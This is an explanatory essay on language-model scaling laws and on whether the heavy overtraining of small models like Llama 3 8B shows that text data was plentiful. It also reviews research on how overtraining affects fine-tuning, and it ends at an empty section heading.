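# What the heavy overtraining of small language models shows about the supply of text data

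## Model size, training text and computing power

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A small model has a few billion parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. Developers set most of them during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A computer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text, and after each batch it adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that came next more probable. Pretraining therefore needs both text and computation, and a developer has to decide how large a model to train with them.

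Some developers have trained small models on amounts of text that would suit a very large one. The usual example is Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024. Some readers infer that text was not scarce. If they are right, a shortage of text cannot be the reason, as some have proposed, that training computation grew much more slowly after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI used to increase training computation about a hundredfold with each GPT generation, but according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. Epoch AI, a research group, mainly credits post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, because it gave better returns at the time. It mentions limited text only as something that might hold back later runs.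 Others give text a bigger role. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, an account by the software vendor Weights & Biases, reports that OpenAI's team describes itself as "no longer compute constrained". The vendor names data as the new bottleneck.

### Counting the computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. To process one token, a model with N parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of them, so about 2N FLOP. Training costs more, because the computer must also work out which way to move every parameter, and that takes about another 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

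C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approximation of 6N FLOP for each training token and 2N for each token that the finished model processes. It holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. For its training, the approximation gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024).

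Training compute (C) is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must halve one to double the other.

### The Chinchilla law

Which split is best? The standard yardstick is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token about one chance in seven. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss at the end of pretraining with a formula that now carries the name of their model, Chinchilla:

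L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by a limited amount of training. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to the losses of finished training runs, not from theory.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to data they reconstructed from the original paper's plots. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With those constants, the law gives the following predictions for different ways of splitting a budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (about what Chinchilla took) between model size and training text.

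| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 140 billion | 0.7 trillion | 5 | 0.064 | 0.097 | 1.978 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 1.979 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |

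Both penalties show diminishing returns, and this is why a best split exists. In the top row the model is already huge, so extra parameters buy little, while the missing text hurts. In the bottom row it is the other way round. At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally, so no trade between them helps. In symbols:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

(For the 70-billion row, both sides come to about 0.028.) This condition and C = 6ND together determine how the best split changes with the budget. The best D grows as C to the power b, where b = α/(α + β), and the best N grows as C to the power 1 − b, so the ratio D/N changes as C to the power 2b − 1. If α and β are equal, b is one half and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget.

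Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated in three ways how best to split a computing budget between model size and training tokens. One method used nine fixed budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes and plotted loss against size; the lowest point on the curve marked the best size. As the budget increased, the best numbers of parameters and tokens grew in nearly equal proportion. Their estimates run from 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model to 205 billion for 10 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for 67 billion, hence the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) on the same budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla scored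 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with their other two methods and with the model they built. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and their refit gives about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever counts are used. A ratio of about 20 therefore looks reliable for Chinchilla's data and scale.

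### The best ratio at large scale

A frontier run, meaning a pretraining run near the largest budget that any developer uses at the time, is far outside that range. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took more than 10,000 times the computation of the largest budget in the valley experiments. Over such a distance, small differences in the exponent b turn into large differences in the ratio. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, a forum essay, sets three developers' fits side by side: those of DeepSeek in China, of Meta for Llama 3, and of the American company Imbue, which used its tuning program CARBS. All three give something between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Extended to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they come apart. (The last column follows from C = 6ND.)

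| Fit | Exponent b | Largest experiments (FLOP) | Best tokens per parameter at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 12 | 9 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 0.53 | 10²² | 41 | 17 trillion |
| Imbue's CARBS | about 0.59 | 3 × 10²¹ | 154 | 32 trillion |

The three rows are not equally reliable. Meta made its own extrapolation, to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and then relied on it for a very expensive training run. Imbue did not report the figure of 154, which the essay derived from a plot. Imbue's *Open-sourcing CARBS* reports an average close to 20 with an upward slope, and calls the result "a weak signal". Imbue's method also differed from Chinchilla's. Imbue used more machines for larger models, which changed how much text each training step covered, and judged models by performance after fine-tuning (a short extra round of training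 on test-like questions) instead of by pretraining loss.

Still, better experiments would probably not settle on one number, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the model and the training text. DeepSeek found that better text lowers it, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at 10 to 12 for two collections of filtered web text, with no trend as budgets grow. Sparse "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, may need far more. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* guesses 120 tokens per active parameter when one parameter in eight is active. The ratio also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best amount of text per parameter is stable when measured in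 bytes rather than tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so 16 of the new tokens carry about as much text as 20 of the old.

The estimated best ratio of training text to model size also depends on the formula used. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) extrapolated one public set of runs to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chinchilla's formula gave about 380 tokens per parameter. A version in which model size and the amount of text interact gave 20 to 40, as did estimates that assumed no formula for the loss. In that set, the best ratio falls as computing budgets grow, but it rises when the interacting formula is fitted to the researchers' own runs.

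The disagreement about the best ratio of tokens to parameters matters less than it might appear. For a given compute budget, the number of tokens needed varies with the square root of the ratio, so a thirteenfold difference in the ratio changes the amount of text needed by only about three and a half times. Loss also changes little near the best ratio. In the table of splits above, a ratio four times too low or too high raises loss by about 0.005, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that loss curves become even flatter around their minimum as compute budgets increase. A frontier run that falls somewhat short of its ideal amount of text would therefore lose little, but one that falls short by a factor of ten would lose considerably more.

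### Overtraining, overfitting and repetition

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. The compute-optimal split between model size and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. The 7-billion-parameter row in the table of splits is an extreme case, with a hundred times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

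Overtraining doesn't make a model worse. By the refitted law, a 7-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.17 after its compute-optimal 140 billion tokens and 2.03 after 14 trillion. But the longer run uses computation inefficiently, since the same amount would have brought a 70-billion-parameter model to 1.97. These figures are illustrative, because Videau and colleagues found that Chinchilla's formula can be off by several percent when model size and the amount of text are badly out of proportion. A developer may accept the higher loss to get a model that is cheaper to run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats tokens per parameter as a measure of how well trained a model is, with the compute-optimal ratio as the baseline, which is less misleading than the term "overtraining".

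Overfitting, unlike overtraining, means that a model has learned the quirks of its training examples and does worse on text it has not seen. It usually results from too many passes over too little text.

Repetition is separate from overtraining, because D counts every token a model processes, whether or not it is new. A run of 15 trillion tokens could be one full pass (an epoch) through 15 trillion distinct tokens or three passes through 5 trillion. Sardana and colleagues overtrained models at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter without repeating any text. Conversely, a trillion-parameter model could train on 4 trillion tokens four times and still have only 16 training tokens per parameter, slightly below the usual rule. All the runs behind the Chinchilla law lasted at most one epoch, so the law describes training on text that isn't repeated.

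### Three meanings of "scarce"

Whether an overtrained small model is evidence against scarcity depends on what "scarce" means, and people use the word for at least three situations.

It can mean that developers have already collected all the text that exists. This is the easiest version to refute, because a developer only has to find a few trillion new tokens for a model of any size.

It can also mean that there isn't enough text for the largest run a developer can afford. Suppose that a developer has 10 trillion good tokens and a computing budget of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run needs about 17 trillion tokens if the best ratio is 41 tokens per parameter, which is more than the developer has, but only about 9 trillion if the best ratio is 12. Under the 20-token rule, 10 trillion tokens is about seventy times what a 7-billion-parameter model needs, so the developer could heavily overtrain small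 models even without enough text for its largest run. At a constant ratio, a hundred times the computation requires ten times the text, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. A run faces a binding data constraint when more usable text would have changed its size or result, and this is the sense that bears on the slowdown after GPT-4.

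Finally, a shortage of text can mean that more text exists but is worse or costs more. Developers throw away much of what they collect. For Llama 3, Meta deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It knew this also removed some good text, but its tests showed strong improvements. Someone who needed more tokens could loosen such filters or pay for licences. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if their quality was high. If they are right, a count of the available tokens is a poor measure of the supply of useful text. A developer in this position can still get more text, but has to weigh it against whatever else the same money could buy.

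## The argument from Llama 3 8B to plentiful text

On 18 April 2024 Meta released the first two models of its Llama 3 family, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. In its announcement, Meta (2024) reported pretraining on more than 15 trillion tokens, all from publicly available sources. For an 8-billion-parameter model that is an enormous amount of text. Meta itself put the Chinchilla-optimal amount for that size at about 200 billion tokens, so it used 75 times as much. In tokens per parameter:

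15 × 10¹² ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 1,875

The usual rule of thumb is 20. (Meta's figure of 200 billion corresponds to 25 tokens per parameter. Under the 20-token rule the optimum would be 160 billion tokens, and the factor would be 94.) The computation follows from C ≈ 6ND:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Training Llama 3 8B took a little more computation than training Chinchilla, and about 2% of what Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter flagship. Under the 20-token rule, the same computation would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta instead trained a model a tenth of that size on ten times the text. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the rule's ratio.

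Meta had already moved in this direction with Llama 2. The smallest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 286 tokens per parameter, according to data from Epoch AI. Nine months later, the smallest Llama 3 model was barely larger, but its dataset was about seven times as large. Those 15 trillion tokens were what Meta kept after filtering the text with classifiers, which it trained on examples that Llama 2 had labeled as good or bad. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space that training on the web's many poor tokens is "a waste of compute".

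The two models were not trained on exactly the same text, though. Nathan Lambert pointed out in *Llama 3* (Interconnects, 2024) that the smaller model's data ended in March 2023 and the larger one's in December 2023.

### Karpathy's remark

Commentators quickly picked up the factor of 75. Willison repeated it in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, citing Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. Karpathy also noted that the Chinchilla law gives the best use of a computing budget, but not a point at which a model stops learning. Since Meta's models were still improving at 15 trillion tokens, he suggested that most models in use might be "significantly undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more", as reported in The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*.

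Karpathy's remark is about how much training a model can absorb, and doesn't imply that enough text exists. A typical small model of the time, such as the smallest Llama 2, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A hundred times that is 200 trillion, and a thousand times is 2,000 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That estimate already allows for several passes over the same text. Taken literally, Karpathy's upper figure would leave even small models short of text.

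### The same pattern at other developers

Llama 3 8B was extreme for its time, but it was part of a trend. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models anyone can download grew by a factor of 3.1 a year between 2022 and mid-2025. Recent models in that study had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or around 400 tokens per parameter.

That growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's data include 32 open-weight models with a known ratio of training tokens to parameters, released between May 2022 and July 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those ratios rises by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 5. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are independent and some of them share a dataset. Two large models from the summer of 2022 also raise the estimate.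 Their developers used only two or three tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio, and without them the estimate falls to about 2.4. Part of the trend therefore comes from developers correcting earlier undertraining. The spread of sparse mixture-of-experts models does not explain the trend, since the dense models alone give 3.7.

The sample has few small models. It leaves out Llama 3 8B, and every model in it from 2024 or 2025 with a known ratio has more than 30 billion active parameters. A tracker by Tramel (2026) includes some of the missing models. IBM trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens in 2024, or 1,500 per parameter. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for all of its Qwen 3 models. The smallest has 600 million parameters, so its ratio is 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the rule of thumb.

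For large sparse models, the ratio of tokens to parameters may or may not look extreme, depending on which parameters are counted. In slides from a talk at Berkeley, Tramel (2026) puts the industry's typical practice at 614 tokens per active parameter but only 36 per total parameter. A dense 8-billion-parameter model is a clearer example because its active and total parameter counts are the same. But nearly all of this evidence comes from developers who publish their models and token counts, and the companies behind most frontier runs publish neither.

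### The inference in four steps

From these facts, a reader can reason as follows.

1. Developers spent about 15 trillion tokens or more on small models, far beyond the compute-optimal amount.
2. They would not have done so if usable text had been short.
3. So usable text was not short.
4. So a shortage of text did not limit the largest training runs.

This reasoning is sensible for most resources. If a farm waters its lawns all through August, its neighbours can fairly conclude that the well isn't dry. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model was somewhat like the lawn, a minor project that took 2% as much computation as the flagship.

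Step 3 also has some support from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* episode, recorded for the release, he was asked about training past the compute-optimal point. He answered that the 70-billion-parameter model was still learning at the end and that "we probably could have fed it more tokens". By his account, Meta ended the run to free its processors for testing ideas for Llama 4, not because it lacked text. His answer was offhand, and "more tokens" could include text the model had already seen, but it is direct evidence from someone who knew why the run ended.

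Each step can still fail. Step 1 uses a token count to measure the amount of text, but the count includes repeats and text that other models generated. The amount of text the example reveals depends on how much of the total was distinct.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, the claim that developers short of text would not train small models this way. If the later trillions of tokens did not improve the models, a developer's willingness to process them is not evidence that they were usable. And even if text were scarce, a company that expects billions of requests could want a heavily trained small model, because small models are cheaper to run.

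A more basic weakness of the comparison with the well is that text, unlike water poured on a lawn, can be used again. If training the 8-billion-parameter model used computation but left Meta with just as much text for its flagship, then a company with too little text for its own flagship could have done the same thing.

Writing about the release in Interconnects, Lambert argued that with runs like these, "you should train on all the data you have" or fall behind. If developers follow that advice, the number of tokens used to train a small model is the size of the developer's collection, and it doesn't indicate whether a larger model could have used more. The flagship was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, almost the same number as the small model, which is consistent with this explanation.

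It also fits an observation in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* that the small models developers had described publicly were not trained on much more text than compute-optimal models. The essay argues that small models should run into a shortage first, because training them on vast amounts of text takes so little computation. If text had been abundant, one might expect an 8-billion-parameter model to be trained on 50 or 100 trillion tokens. Zuckerberg's explanation, that Meta needed its processors elsewhere, is reasonable for the 70-billion-parameter model but less convincing for the 8-billion one, where doubling the tokens would have added only another 2% of the flagship's computation.

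Step 4 moves from small models to the largest ones, and the meaning of "short" changes with it. A collection that was ample for 8 billion parameters may not have been enough for a frontier run. That depends on how much text the largest runs needed, which cannot be determined from Llama 3 8B.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weaker conclusion is that at least 15 trillion tokens of usable text existed by early 2024, and that a developer found them worth processing even for a small model. This is easy to confuse with the stronger conclusion that no frontier run lacked text.

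The weak conclusion needs little beyond step 1, provided that most of the tokens were distinct and the later ones helped. It is still informative, because Llama 3's dataset alone is larger than an earlier estimate of all high-quality text. In 2022, *Will we run out of data?* put that stock at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would be using all of it by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues later raised the estimate fivefold, mainly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work at least as well as books and papers. Since Meta used public sources, other developers with enough money and engineers could presumably have collected a similar dataset.

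But the weak conclusion applies only to training runs up to a certain size. At 20 tokens per parameter, 15 trillion tokens suit a dense model of 750 billion parameters, which takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Llama 3 8B doesn't show whether there was enough text for a larger run, so the strong conclusion needs other evidence.

### Who argues for plenty, and who uses the same facts against it

Several writers have come close to the strong conclusion, though on other grounds. *Musings on Text Data Wall* comes closest, by estimating how large a training run the available text could support. It assumes 100 trillion useful tokens of natural text and 20 passes over them. At about 150 tokens per parameter, that would support a run of 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4's computation, on a training system that would cost about $800 billion with 2025 hardware. If those assumptions hold, developers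 would run short of money well before they ran short of text. The weak point is the assumption of 20 passes, which the essay extrapolates from much smaller experiments. In Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data*, Lambert defends the narrower claim that only open training data is running out.

Another argument that text was plentiful is that developers rarely reported repeating it in 2024, outside specialised areas such as code. Repetition is the obvious remedy for a shortage, so its apparent rarity suggests that new text was still available. The evidence is weak because frontier companies publish little, which leaves a small sample of developers, but it does at least address whether developers behaved as though they had run short.

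Villalobos and colleagues expect overtraining to bring a shortage sooner. By the square-root rule, a hundredfold overtrained model needs ten times as much text as a compute-optimal model trained with the same computation. In their projections, datasets reach the size of the whole stock of text in 2028 if developers train compute-optimally, in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold. The two earlier dates apply only if developers overtrain their largest models. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on text already gathered for a flagship model does not bring a shortage closer. The largest dataset in Tramel's tracker has about 40 trillion tokens, still far below the estimated stock of 300 trillion.

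The most direct challenge to step 4 came in December 2024 from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. It argued that text on the internet was growing more slowly than computing power, and that trillion-parameter models had as a result been trained on fewer tokens than the Chinchilla law recommends. It also described Llama as deliberately overtrained to make it cheaper to run. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about the largest models, because their developers keep the token counts secret.

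## Whether small models keep improving with more text

The argument from Llama 3 8B works only if the later trillions of tokens improved the model. Meta reported in its announcement that both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model continued to improve "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. Log-linear improvement means that each additional token helps less as the total grows.

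### Log-linear gains

If performance improves log-linearly with the number of training tokens, each doubling of the text brings the same gain but takes twice as many new tokens as the last. Going from 200 billion tokens (Meta's figure for the compute-optimal amount) to 15 trillion takes about 6.2 doublings. The final doubling, from 7.5 to 15 trillion, uses half of all the text and brings about a sixth of the improvement. A token at the end of such a run adds about one seventy-fifth as much improvement as a token at the 200-billion mark.

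The announcement doesn't give the gain per doubling or the measure of performance that Meta used. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. As a model with 8 billion parameters trains on more text, the text penalty B/D^β shrinks, but the size penalty A/N^α stays at 0.173 (with the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues). The last column uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, which give a size penalty of 0.175.

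| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Text penalty (refitted) | Predicted loss (refitted) | Text penalty (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 trillion | 25 | 0.153 | 2.144 | 0.281 |
| 2 trillion | 250 | 0.066 | 2.056 | 0.148 |
| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.032 | 2.022 | 0.084 |

With the refitted constants, the 1.8 trillion tokens between the first two rows lower the loss by 0.087. The next 13 trillion lower it by only 0.034, so the model typically assigns about 3.5% more probability to the right next token. The gain per trillion tokens is about eighteen times smaller. By the end, the text penalty is less than a fifth of the size penalty, and even unlimited text could not bring the loss below 1.990. The original constants give a larger drop of 0.064 for the last 13 trillion tokens, but they come from the faulty fit.

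The formula predicts that each doubling of the training text helps less than the one before, whereas Meta described equal gains. With the refitted constants, going from 7.5 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss about a quarter as much as going from 200 to 400 billion. Both can be right if Meta was looking at benchmark scores. In experiments by Sardana and colleagues, a given decrease in loss improved test scores more when the loss was already low, so scores can keep rising steadily while the loss curve flattens.

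### Experiments beyond the usual ratio

The formula can't show whether small models really keep learning, because it assumes that more text always lowers the loss, and its constants come mostly from runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models in six sizes, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, for a single epoch each on web text and code, with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. They measured the loss and the average score on tests of factual knowledge, common sense, reading, language understanding and symbolic problems. Loss kept falling and the average score kept rising as far as the runs went.

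They were looking for a plateau partly because De Vries had suggested in 2023 that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up with the compute-optimal model, whatever amount of text it got. They found no sign of this, although they allow that things may change beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter. (The Chinchilla formula does imply a limit of this kind, at about 15% of the optimal size with the refitted constants, because the size penalty never goes away. Llama 3 8B has about a tenth of the parameters that would have been optimal for its training computation, so by the formula no amount of text would bring it level.)

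The evidence at extreme ratios comes from one very small model, with 150 million parameters, which was the only one trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Its longest run used 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of Llama 3's dataset. The 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, well beyond what the experiment covered for models near its size.

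The late gains were also smaller than ordinary runs would suggest. Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, and when they added longer and longer runs to the fit, the curves became flatter. For an 8-billion-parameter model that goes from 200 billion to 15 trillion tokens, the fit to ordinary runs predicts that loss falls by about 0.38, while the fit to all the runs predicts about 0.17. Both numbers are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded constants. A developer who judged the value of extra text from ordinary runs would have overestimated it by a factor of about two.

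Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, to test whether small runs can predict the loss of an overtrained model. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They left out any run that would have needed more tokens than the dataset held. They then fitted a formula to five of the smallest runs, only one of which was overtrained, and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was off by 0.7%, although that run took 300 times as much computation as the five small runs combined.

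This is strong evidence against a sudden plateau, at least up to 640 tokens per parameter. It is weaker evidence about how much the last tokens contribute. For a loss between 2 and 3, a 0.7% error is about 0.015 to 0.02, which is more than the total reduction in loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts from doubling the data from 7.5 to 15 trillion tokens. Predictions of test performance were less exact. Gadre and colleagues predicted the same model's average error on 17 tasks to within 3.6%, but predictions for individual tasks were often far off.

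When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, so that the model grows along with its text, a family of overtrained models improves with computation about as fast as a family of compute-optimal ones. Gadre and colleagues found that the exponent of the scaling law hardly changes with the amount of overtraining, and Sardana and colleagues saw nearly parallel lines for ratios from 20 to 500. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports the same for xLSTM, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Because the model grows in these comparisons, they don't show that a model of fixed size keeps improving at a steady rate with more text.

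Improvement may slow even more than the standard formulas predict. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes cases where this happens as the model or the dataset grows, which fits the flatter curves from the 47-model experiment. But none of these experiments found a point at which more new text made a small model's loss worse.

### Harm after fine-tuning

Before people use a model, developers fine-tune it, for example on sample conversations. Gadre and colleagues left open whether the benefit of overtraining survives this step, and evidence that it might not appeared a year later.

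In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took published copies saved at many points during pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same conversations. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was roughly as good as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers called this effect "catastrophic overtraining".

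The saved copies all came from one run, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as token count. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers normally reduce it as training goes on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added random noise of a fixed strength to the finished models' parameters, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. At first, longer pretraining improved the model by more than it increased the damage, so the model was still better after the noise or fine-tuning. Beyond some number of tokens, further pretraining made the result worse. That number was lower when the changes to the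 parameters were larger.

Lower learning rates during fine-tuning reduced the damage, but the models often learned the new task less well. Even when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each task, more pretraining eventually worsened the general language ability of their 30-million-parameter models for four of the six tasks they show.

They also worked out why this can happen in a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one after another, starting with the strongest. Write σₙ for the strength of the nth pattern, d for the width of the network and γ² for the variance of the noise. Once the network has learned the nth pattern, its loss after the noise changes by at least

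(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

This is positive, so the loss goes up, when σₙ is smaller than 2dγ². Learning a weak pattern lowers the loss by less than the noise raises it by damaging that pattern. Real language models are much more complicated, but the same effect is plausible in overtraining, where models presumably learn mostly weak patterns from the late tokens.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to Llama 3 8B. In OLMo-1B the harm appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens (about 2,500 per parameter), which is above Llama 3 8B's 1,875 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the tipping point depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, which nobody has shown, Llama 3 8B was fairly close to it.

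### Later tests of the harm

Work published in 2026 mostly confirms that long pretraining can make a model fragile, but suggests that developers can avoid much of the damage.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem to the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens alone. They measured how much a model's predictions change when its parameters move slightly. In two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, this sensitivity stayed flat, then rose sharply when the rate began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. The falling rate also can't be the whole explanation, because the learning rate always ended at zero in the controlled runs of Springer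 and colleagues, and longer runs still produced more fragile models, although a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates.

If the falling learning rate is the cause, keeping it constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model with a constant rate scored 1.1 points higher on average than the best model with a falling rate, although its loss before fine-tuning was 0.127 above the lowest. The smaller model gained 0.3 points, and the advantage also held in a test with 2 trillion tokens. That loss difference is nearly four times the reduction the refitted Chinchilla formula gives for Llama 3 8B's last 13 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because the losses come from different data,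 but other training choices can evidently affect the finished model more than those tokens did.

Some of the researchers who first reported the problem have since found another remedy. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a training method that favours parameter settings where small changes do little harm. At 20 to 150 million parameters, standard training again produced more fragile models as the token count rose, and the new method's advantage also grew. They then used the method for a final 50 billion tokens of training on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion. The model lost 31% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, but the method didn't help when they fine-tuned it on a music dataset.

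It also lost 40% less when they compressed it by storing each parameter in 4 bits. Developers often compress small models to make them cheaper to run, and Watts and colleagues found that compression, like fine-tuning, does more damage after longer pretraining. A developer who overtrains a model to save on running costs may therefore lose some of the saving.

The most direct reply changes fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B test with two fine-tuning datasets. With ordinary fine-tuning, they too found that performance fell as pretraining got longer. But when they started fine-tuning with the original pretraining objective and shifted gradually to the new one, performance held steady or rose with more pretraining. On one of the datasets, the copy pretrained on the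 most tokens did best. Mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also helped. So the late tokens had taught OLMo-1B something useful, and the abrupt switch to new data had been destroying it.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, tested whether a small overtrained model still beats a larger compute-optimal one after fine-tuning, if both get the same computation for training and for answering. The small model can make more attempts at each question, and a question counts as solved if any attempt is right. On a set of science questions, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters solved 66.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 57.6% for the best compute-optimal model, which had 347 million. The overtrained models also did better on the other two datasets, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower than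 before fine-tuning. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Part of the advantage comes from the extra attempts, so the result doesn't show that more text improves a single answer.

These results make it likely that the extra tokens improved Llama 3 8B. The strongest evidence against this comes from a smaller model trained at a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, and it largely disappears with gentler fine-tuning. But the improvement from the last several trillion tokens was probably small.

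### What extra text is worth to a larger model

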